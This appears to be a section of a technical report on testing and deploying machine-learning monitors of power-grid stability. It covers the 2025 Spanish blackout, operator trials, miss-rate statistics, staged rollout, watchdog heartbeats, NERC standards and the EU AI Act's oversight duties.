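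There had been weaker signs. The voltage had varied more than usual during the morning, although it mostly stayed within limits. The evening before, a generating unit in Andalusia had become unavailable. Another unit replaced it overnight, but on the morning of 28 April the Spanish grid operator, Red Eléctrica, concluded from security assessments that it did not need a replacement for the rest of the day. This left few conventional plants that could adjust their reactive power continuously, and Bialek notes that most of them were in the centre and north of the country, although voltage has to be controlled locally.

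Recordings of control-room calls have added to the dispute over what operators knew. According to Brussels Signal's *Truth is out* (2026), an operator warned at 12:26 that the Almaraz nuclear plant was "varying a lot" and might trip. Catalan News' *Audio recordings reveal warning signs months before 2025 blackout* (2026) describes calls about unstable voltage as early as January 2025. InSpain.news' *Spain blackout audios raise fresh questions* reports Red Eléctrica's objection that the recordings have been presented selectively.

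The recordings came out during a political argument about who was to blame, and short extracts are poor evidence of what a whole control room understood. The recordings suggest that people reported unusual behaviour. To judge whether operators should have acted on those reports, one would also need to know how often similar calls came on days when nothing went wrong.

Red Eléctrica (2026) reads the final report as showing that none of its own actions caused the blackout. According to the panel's presentation, the report does not assign responsibility to anyone. Bialek reports that the Spanish competition and energy regulator opened proceedings against Red Eléctrica and power companies in April 2026.

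#### What a learned monitor might have missed

A learned monitor might well have missed the danger at 12:25. ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* (2026) describes the event as the first blackout in continental Europe to involve a cascade of generator disconnections with rising voltage. A training database built from the usual short circuits and generator losses might have contained no such case.

The simulated labels might also have been wrong. Some plants disconnected at lower voltages than the rules required, and several large conventional generators absorbed less reactive power than they should have. Grid operators could barely observe small rooftop solar systems, some of which also disconnected. A simulator that assumed correct settings could have shown the grid surviving, and a monitor trained on its results would have learned to predict the same outcome.

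The operators on 28 April followed a protocol that achieved its purpose, so a faster oscillation alert alone would probably have led them to take the same measures sooner. The event shows that an alert should not recommend a remedy for one danger without checking its effect on others. For an oscillation, the alert could list the expected voltage after each proposed measure and the reactor capacity that would remain.

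### A trial of a machine-learning adviser

Unlike investigations, trials can test how the same person performs with and without a tool. *Operator Insights and Usability Evaluation of Machine Learning Assistance* (Wenskovitch, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) describes a trial at the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL), which has a realistic simulated control room. The trial tested ACAT, an early prototype that uses a neural network to recommend actions when the loss of a piece of equipment would push the grid beyond its limits.

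The trial had one participant, a research engineer with a doctorate in power systems who had worked for several power companies and had control-room experience. The pandemic had made working operators hard to recruit. The engineer acted as reliability coordinator, transmission operator and the person who balances supply and demand, roles that different people normally fill.

After a training session, the engineer worked through a set of scenarios of about ten minutes each. In each one, the engineer had to identify the problem, choose a remedy and carry it out on the simulated grid. The engineer did every scenario twice, on different days, once with ACAT and once with only the operations manual and personal experience.

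| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Time to finish | Slightly shorter without ACAT, not statistically significant |
| Number of actions | Slightly lower without ACAT, not statistically significant |
| Mental workload, estimated from heart rate | Rose slightly earlier with ACAT |
| Trust | Lower in ACAT than in the usual procedures in five of six scenarios |

The engineer often disregarded ACAT's advice, which helps explain why the tool made so little difference. Some recommendations did not match normal operating practice. ACAT also identified locations by bus number, while operators know substations by name, so the engineer would have had to translate each recommendation before using it. The complaint about bus numbers in the previous section comes from this one person.

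Wenskovitch and colleagues suggest that making a system more transparent may not be enough to build trust in it, and that developers should also improve its performance. This is sensible advice for a tool whose recommendations conflict with operating procedures, because operators may be right to have little trust in it.

The trial supports few other conclusions. One person's results can't show how operators in general would respond, and the engineer became faster over time by getting to know the simulated grid. The engineer also felt they didn't know ACAT well enough to judge its reliability. Most importantly for a learned monitor, the trial tested recommended actions, not stability alerts. Every scenario contained a real problem, so the engineer never had to decide whether a warning was false.

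### Later studies with grid operators

The GridOptions evaluation is better evidence because its participants were eight senior operators working at TenneT, and the tool was built for their grid. But the study included no bad advice and did not compare the operators' decisions with and without the tool. Koster and colleagues' sessions with TenneT operators did not measure a tool's effect either.

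The AI4REALNET project has planned a broader evaluation, including the workload and trust measurements mentioned earlier. CORDIS reports that the project has also built programs that simulate cyberattacks and equipment failures to test how well AI tools cope with them, but gives no results from grid operators for the period up to September 2025.

A test under simulated failures could be especially useful if operators take part, because it would show whether they notice when the AI is wrong. If the programs test only the AI agents, the results won't show how operators respond.

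### Which laboratory findings have been tested

The table compares the main laboratory findings with the four investigations and the studies at PNNL and TenneT. An event can be consistent with a finding without testing it, because nobody knows what the same operators would have done under other conditions.

| Laboratory finding | Evidence from these grid operators |
|---|---|
| People respond to fewer alarms when many are false (the cry-wolf effect) | Not tested |
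| People take silence as a sign that all is well | Not tested; the 2003 blackout is consistent with it |
| People keep responding to unreliable alarms if they can check them quickly | Not tested |
| Extra tasks make people ignore some alarms | Not tested; the coordinator's staff in 2011 had trouble following alarms while overloaded |
| Priorities reduce errors when many alarms arrive at once | Not tested; an operator with eight categories still struggled in 2011 |
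| Graded alarms improve decisions when people cannot check | Not tested |
| Perceived precision predicts responses better than trust does | Not tested; both studies measured trust, but in tools that give advice |
| Responses change after months of use | Not tested |

The most important gap in the evidence is the size of the cry-wolf effect, the decline in operators' response to warnings as false alarms increase. The best threshold for a learned monitor depends on this effect, but it has been measured only in laboratory participants. None of the four investigations identifies false alarms as the reason operators failed to act. The effect could still be large in control rooms, because an operator who ignores a warning after many false ones may not tell investigators, and there is usually no investigation if no fault follows.

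The investigations better support some simpler requirements, which don't depend on how well student experiments apply to operators. Alerts should appear where operators can see them, and operators should be told when a monitor stops working. Alerts should also show where a problem comes from and how long operators have to respond. A company can check all of this in its own control room before it knows how its operators will react to false alarms.

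## Testing the monitor before and after it goes live

No single test can show that a learned monitor is ready for a control room. Tests on stored data measure how often the model is wrong, but they don't show how operators respond to its alerts. Observing those responses in a live trial exposes customers to the monitor's mistakes. A company can limit this exposure by testing in stages and setting the pass marks for each stage before it sees the results. The sequence in the table is a proposal, not an industry standard.

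| Stage | What happens | What to measure |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Stored data | Engineers test the finished monitor on later months and on switching configurations absent from its training | Insecure episodes caught, warning time, false alarms per day, share of states not assessed |
| 2. Replay | The monitor receives recordings of past disturbances and of ordinary days | Whether and when it raises an alert, whether it names the right place, what it does when data are missing |
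| 3. Silent running | The monitor runs on live data beside the existing tools, and operators don't see its output | Alerts per day and how they bunch, delay, downtime, disagreements with full simulation |
| 4. Simulator sessions | Operators handle simulated shifts with and without the monitor | Dangers resolved in time, unnecessary actions, time to notice that the monitor is wrong or has stopped |
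| 5. Limited release | Operators receive alerts for a few contingencies, and existing procedures stay in force | The same, plus the cost of precautions and changes over several months |
| 6. Periodic review | Engineers repeat the earlier tests on new data, at fixed dates and after major changes | Trends in all these measures |

If the monitor fails a stage and engineers change it, they should restart testing with the stored data, because the earlier results came from a different version.

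### Counting episodes instead of five-minute states

Operators treat a run of insecure states as one episode, so the tests should count episodes too. Suppose a month has 8,640 five-minute states, of which 86 are insecure. Eighty form one episode of almost seven hours, and the other six form a half-hour episode. The table compares three monitors that each flag 80 of the 86 states.

| What the monitor misses | Recall by state | Episodes caught within 10 minutes |
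|---|---|---|
| The whole short episode | 93% | 1 of 2 |
| The first three states of each episode | 93% | 0 of 2 |
| Six scattered states late in the long episode | 93% | 2 of 2 |

Accuracy is even less informative when insecure states are rare, since a monitor that never raised an alert would still classify 99 per cent of that month's states correctly.

Before counting episodes, engineers need to decide how long the grid must stay secure before the next insecure state counts as a new episode, how late an alert can come and still be useful, and which location it must name. An alert about the northern corridor shouldn't count as a success if the danger was in the south.

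A monitor that raised one alert and never cleared it would catch every episode, so engineers should also report how many separate false alarms occur per day and how many hours per day a false alarm stays on the screen. Scores for individual states still help check calibration, since the monitor gives each state its own probability.

### Tests on later months and new configurations

The simplest way to test a model is to set aside a random sample of grid states. This test is too easy, because the model may be trained on the state at 14:00 and tested on the almost identical state at 14:05.

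In the Slovenian study, the choice of test determined which method looked more accurate. In an ordinary comparison, the archive method of Cerar and colleagues had an average error of 51 milliseconds, against 55 for gradient boosting. When they excluded states recorded within three hours of the one under test, the archive method became much less accurate, while the error of gradient boosting rose by only 8.6 per cent, which made gradient boosting the more accurate of the two.

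Engineers could train the monitor on data from January to September, skip a few days and test it on the following months. In a separate test, they should exclude every state of some switching configurations from training and test the monitor on those configurations. If it does well on later months but badly on new configurations, it probably needs training on more simulated outages rather than on newer data.

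Even a long test period can't show how often a monitor misses insecure states if none occur. The seven months of Slovenian data included no states that were insecure at a limit of 100 milliseconds, so recall at that limit was undefined. The data could still show how often the monitor had an estimate. At 150 milliseconds, Cerar and colleagues found a recall of 92.5 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 90.3 to 94.4. They calculated this interval by resampling individual states, but grid conditions persist for hours, so the true uncertainty is probably larger.

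### How many insecure cases a test needs

If a monitor misses a share *m* of insecure cases, the chance that it catches all of *n* independent cases is

(1 − *m*)^*n*.

A monitor that misses 1 per cent of unstable cases has a 0.99^300, or about 4.9 per cent, chance of detecting all 300 in a test. The chance is smaller if the miss rate is higher. A perfect record on 300 cases therefore supports a miss rate below about 1 per cent with 95 per cent confidence. For a perfect record on *n* cases, this upper limit is approximately 3/*n*.

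A test can also allow for some misses, but it then needs more cases.

| Misses in the test | Cases needed to support a miss rate below 5% | Cases needed to support a miss rate below 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 299 |
| 1 | 93 | 473 |
| 2 | 124 | 628 |

Engineers must choose a row before the test. If they start with 299 cases, find a miss and keep adding cases until the monitor passes, the confidence is lower than 95 per cent.

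A small test also rejects many good monitors. A monitor with a true miss rate of 0.5 per cent, half the permitted rate, has only a 22 per cent chance of catching all 300 cases. The example monitor misses 5 per cent of insecure states and would almost certainly fail. A company that wants a miss rate below 1 per cent needs either a better monitor or a lower threshold, which would cause more false alarms.

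The cases also have to be independent, which is harder than collecting 300 of them. Suppose engineers take ten insecure states from each of 30 afternoons, and the monitor's errors within an afternoon have a correlation of 0.5. The effective number of cases is then

300 / (1 + 9 × 0.5) ≈ 55,

and a perfect record supports only a miss rate below about 5 per cent.

Live operation produces too few cases to test the monitor in a reasonable time. A grid with two separate insecure episodes a month would need more than 12 years to produce 300, and its lines and power stations would change in the meantime. Real instabilities are much rarer. A grid that lost synchronism once every ten years would need 3,000 years to produce 300 examples.

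Any claim of a very low miss rate therefore depends on simulation. An honest claim would be that the monitor missed none of 300 independent cases, drawn from a stated range of conditions, that the company's simulator classified as insecure. The range matters because if most of the cases are far beyond the stability limit, the monitor will seem better than it would on a realistic mix with more borderline cases. If the company wants the same assurance for each of ten corridors, it needs about 300 such cases per corridor.

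Real disturbances can still help test the simulator. Most faults do not destabilise the grid, but PMUs record how generators swing and voltages recover after each one. If the simulator repeatedly predicts smaller swings than the PMUs measure, its "secure" labels deserve less confidence, however well the monitor reproduces them.

### Replaying past disturbances

A replay sends recorded measurements to the monitor in their original order, with the original delays and gaps. This can reveal problems that don't show up in a clean database, such as a measurement that arrives too late or a substation whose name differs between two systems.

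Engineers should not use the test disturbances to train the monitor or set its alert threshold. They should also replay ordinary days, since a monitor that alerts before every past disturbance is not useful if it alerts just as often when nothing is wrong. Ideally, the people judging the alerts should not know which days had disturbances.

Replaying a past disturbance through the monitor can be useful even if it produces no alert. If the disturbance involved a mechanism that the monitor does not cover, such as the cascade of rising voltage in Spain in 2025, the company learns about a gap in its protection. It can then add simulated cases of that kind or use another tool to detect the danger. However, a company has too few past disturbances to estimate the monitor's miss rate from replays.

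### Running silently beside existing tools

During silent running, the monitor assesses the live grid and engineers record every alert it would have sent. This gives a good estimate of the false-alarm rate but a poor estimate of the miss rate, because insecure episodes are rare. Under the earlier assumptions of 2.9 separate false alarms a day and two insecure episodes a month, three months would produce about 260 false alarms but only six insecure episodes. Even if the monitor caught all six, the result would support only the claim that the miss rate is below 39 per cent.

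Engineers also need to simulate states that the monitor did not flag, because otherwise they will not find its misses. A random sample is inefficient. In the first section's example, 9,392 unflagged states contained six misses, so simulating 1,000 of them at random would find fewer than one on average. Engineers could instead simulate every unflagged state near the threshold and one in 50 of the rest. Each miss found in the one-in-50 sample would count as about 50 in the estimate of total misses. That estimate would be rough, but it would account for misses where the monitor was confident.

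Comparing the monitor with the company's existing dynamic security assessment (DSA) takes almost no extra work, since both are already running. But agreement between them is weak evidence if the monitor was trained on data from the same simulator that the DSA uses.

The company also needs a rule for real dangers found during this stage. If a full simulation confirms an insecure state that the existing tools have missed, the engineer should telephone the control room and record the call, even if this compromises the experiment.

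### Sessions with operators

Simulator sessions are the first stage that tests the operator and the monitor together. Each operator should work one session with the monitor and one without it, and half should start without it. The two sessions should have similar problems in different parts of the grid, because in the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory trial described earlier, the engineer repeated the same scenarios and became faster simply by getting to know them.

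The sessions should include false alarms, missed instabilities, states for which the monitor gives no estimate, and a monitor that freezes. The share of alerts that are justified should be close to what engineers measured during silent running, because an operator who sees only justified alerts will learn to trust every one. Some sessions need to be long and mostly quiet, because an operator who faces an emergency every ten minutes will be far more watchful than on a normal night shift.

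The main results should be the share of insecure states that operators make secure in time and the number of unnecessary redispatches. Companies have few operators, so these results will be imprecise. For example, if 20 operators each face one instability that the monitor misses, and all 20 find it by other means, the evidence supports only a detection rate of at least 86 per cent for that kind of case.

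### Limited release

Control rooms have little experience deploying such tools. In 2025, Leyli-abadi and colleagues described GridOptions as the first AI-based decision-support tool that a transmission operator had deployed in its control room. A cautious release would at first cover only a few contingencies for which operators have a clear remedy, and show only alerts that a full simulation has confirmed. The company should decide in advance what would end the trial, such as more than two false alarms a day for a week.

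Wang and Baiocchi propose a staggered trial in which people gain or lose a tool at different times. This design could separate the effect of first using the tool from the effect of habit. While the tool is hidden from some participants, it keeps running and records what it would have recommended. But two of their assumptions fit a control room poorly.

Comparing operators who have the monitor with operators who don't relies on the assumption that one person's access does not affect another person's decisions. Operators on the same shift share screens and talk to each other, so the grid company would have to assign the monitor to whole shift teams, which leaves very few teams to compare. Even then, a team that acts on the monitor's alerts can change the state of the grid that the next team takes over.

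Trials of the monitor also rely on its algorithm staying the same throughout. If engineers retrain the monitor halfway through, they can't tell whether a change in operators' behaviour comes from experience or from the new version. Freezing the monitor for months could leave it out of date, so a shorter trial may be the better compromise.

Wang and Baiocchi cite research in which an algorithm's early mistakes made people sceptical of its later advice. This is a good reason to find false alarms during silent running, where possible, rather than during the limited release.

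### Judging an alert after a successful precaution

Suppose the monitor raises an alert at 14:05, the operator lowers a power station's output by 14:20, and the grid runs normally for the rest of the day. This outcome doesn't show whether the alert was right.

To settle this, the company has to save the grid's state at 14:05. The record should include the measurements, the network model, the generators in service and the version of the monitor. Engineers can then simulate the flagged contingency on the saved state, without the operator's action, and repeat the simulation on the state at 14:20.

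| Saved state at 14:05 | State at 14:20 | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Insecure | Secure | The alert was justified and the grid is no longer insecure |
| Insecure | Insecure | The alert was justified but the remedy was too weak |
| Secure | Secure | False alarm and unnecessary precaution |
| Secure | Insecure | False alarm, and the action or another change created a danger |

Other changes between 14:05 and 14:20 could also explain the improvement in the first row. To check whether the operator's action caused it, engineers can apply only that action to the saved state and run the simulation again.

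Alerts about the future are harder to judge. If the monitor warned at 14:05 that the margin would run out at 14:25, the state saved at 14:05 was still secure, so engineers have to reconstruct 14:25. They use the demand, wind and outages that actually occurred, and return the power station to its output before the redispatch. This gives a reasonable estimate of what would have happened, but it is less certain than simulating a saved state because other generators may have responded to the redispatch.

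If engineers judged alerts by whether trouble followed, they would count successful precautions as false alarms, and an accurate monitor could appear unreliable. Retraining on these results would be dangerous because the model would learn that states it had correctly flagged were secure. Re-simulating the flagged states avoids this error, but the simulator may have faults of its own, so engineers should check a sample of alerts with longer simulations or a separately maintained model.

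### When the monitor itself fails

In the blackout of 2003, failed alarm software left operators with an empty alarm list, which shows that a monitor itself needs to be monitored. The usual solution is a heartbeat, a signal that a program sends at regular intervals. A separate watchdog notifies the operator if the signal stops.

A learned monitor should send a heartbeat each time it completes an assessment, because a program stuck waiting for new data can still send signals. If assessments run every five minutes, the watchdog might notify the operator after six minutes without a result. Engineers can test the whole chain by regularly sending a known insecure state through a copy of the monitor and checking that a test alert arrives.

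A working monitor can still receive bad data. NERC's *Technical Rationale for Reliability Standard TOP-010-1(i)* (2020) gives examples of problems that control rooms should detect: values outside a set range, readings not updated within a set time, values entered by hand and data otherwise marked as suspect. A learned monitor should carry these data-quality flags through to its result. For example, it shouldn't present an assessment as current if the assessment depends on a flow reading that is 20 minutes old.

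Every update can introduce new errors, even if the new version is more accurate on average. The new version should run beside the old one without alerting operators, and engineers should simulate the states on which the two disagree. They also need fresh test cases, because if they try ten versions on the same 300 cases and keep the one with no misses, that version may have passed partly by luck. The company should keep the old version available so that it can switch back within minutes.

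When the monitor stops and operators return to their earlier procedure, they should also tell neighbouring control rooms that depend on their results. One American office failed to do this before the 2011 blackout.

If the monitor fails, operators can rely only on the skills they have kept. Utility Dive reported in September 2026 that a New York audit of utilities' use of AI had warned of a "growing dependency". Companies can run simulator drills in which the monitor stops without notice, and measure how long operators take to notice and whether they still spot the danger. Comparing the results with those from before the monitor went live would show whether operators' skills had declined. Drills on the live grid are riskier, so an engineer should watch the monitor throughout while it is hidden from operators.

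### Periodic review

A yearly review suits slow changes in the grid, but a new power station, a new line or a major software update should trigger an earlier one. Reviewers should also check whether the list of contingencies is still complete.

A recent example is an urgent notice from NERC about data centres and other computing loads, described in the *CMEP Monthly Update Letter May 2026* (2026) from ReliabilityFirst, one of the regional bodies that enforce North American reliability standards. NERC had seen customers suddenly reduce large loads, and significant oscillations that developed within seconds and left little or no room for a real-time response. Grid companies had to report on seven required actions by 3 August 2026. A monitor could pass every test on its old list and still not cover these events. Because operators have little or no time to respond once such an event starts, the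 monitor would have to warn beforehand that the grid could not withstand one.

### North American reliability standards

The North American standards regulate the data, analysis and alarm systems around learned monitors, but do not set a maximum miss rate or false-alarm rate for the monitors.

WECC's *TOP-010-1*, the British Columbia edition of the standard, requires transmission operators and the organisations that balance supply and demand to have an "alarm process monitor" that notifies operators when the software that processes real-time alarms fails. NERC explains that the monitor can be a heartbeat or watchdog program in the same system or a separate one, but it must not fail together with the alarm software. NERC removed the word "independent" from an earlier draft's description of the monitor for clarity.

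This requirement does not fully cover a learned monitor. If the model stops but the alarm software keeps working, the company may comply while operators wait for alerts that can't come. A second requirement may help, because it makes transmission operators have a procedure for showing staff the quality of the analysis behind their real-time assessments. NERC lists stability analysis as an example of such analysis. The second requirement would presumably cover a learned monitor that is part of the official assessment, but it might not cover one that only offers extra advice. NERC's *IRO-018-1(i)* is the corresponding standard for reliability coordinators.

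### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act places its strictest duties on "high-risk" systems, which include safety components in the management and operation of electricity supply. These duties do not yet apply to grid monitors. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which amended the Act in July 2026, postponed them for critical infrastructure from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, as the National Law Review confirms.

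A system already in service by then is exempt unless its design later changes significantly, but high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. Companies that often retrain their monitors will need to know whether retraining counts as a significant design change.

Companies that provide or use AI must already take steps to help their staff understand it, whether or not the system is high-risk. The amended law does not require them to guarantee any particular level of understanding.

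#### Whether a learned monitor is high-risk

It is uncertain whether a grid-stability monitor counts as high-risk, because the draft guidance supports both answers. The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure*, a page of examples, classes a system as high-risk if it detects anomalies in grid data to support decisions on critical functions such as grid stability. But it excludes a system that warns the control centre of a coming outage if the warning is only one of several precautions and is not essential for safe operation. It also excludes anomaly detection whose results a human operator checks.

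The Commission's reasoning about warnings is incomplete because it does not discuss missed instabilities. It notes that a wrong warning does not itself cause an outage, which is true of most false alarms. But when a monitor gives no warning, operators who rely on it may stop looking for the danger themselves. The amended Act also treats a component as a safety component if its failure endangers people's health and safety or property, so the effect of a missed instability should matter.

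The company has a fair argument that the monitor is an extra precaution if full dynamic security assessment (DSA) continues alongside it and operators keep their usual limits. That argument is probably weaker if the monitor replaces DSA or lets operators run the grid closer to its limits.

The examples are not law and may change. According to Secure Privacy, a compliance company, the Commission extended its consultation on the draft to 23 July 2026 and promised a final version by the end of the year. The law firm McCann FitzGerald, in its *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, reads the draft as a "narrow gateway" to high-risk status because a system must meet several conditions at once.

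#### Human oversight and automation bias

If a monitor is high-risk, the European Commission's *Article 14*, the EU AI Act's text on human oversight, requires the provider to design it so that people can oversee it effectively. Operators must be able to understand the monitor's limits, interpret or disregard its output, and stop it safely. They must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output.

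A requirement that operators be aware of automation bias is weak. An operator can know about the bias and still overlook a danger because the monitor gave no alert. A training course might satisfy the wording of the requirement, but simulator sessions that deliberately include missed instabilities give much better evidence of whether oversight works. Operators can safely stop the monitor only if they have a working fallback.

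The European Commission's *Article 26* summarises the duties that also fall on the company using the system: competent human oversight, monitoring the system in operation, reporting risks and incidents, and keeping logs for at least six months. Six months is too short to measure a learned monitor's misses, because a grid with two insecure episodes a month would produce only 12 in that time. A company that wants to measure them should keep its saved states for years.
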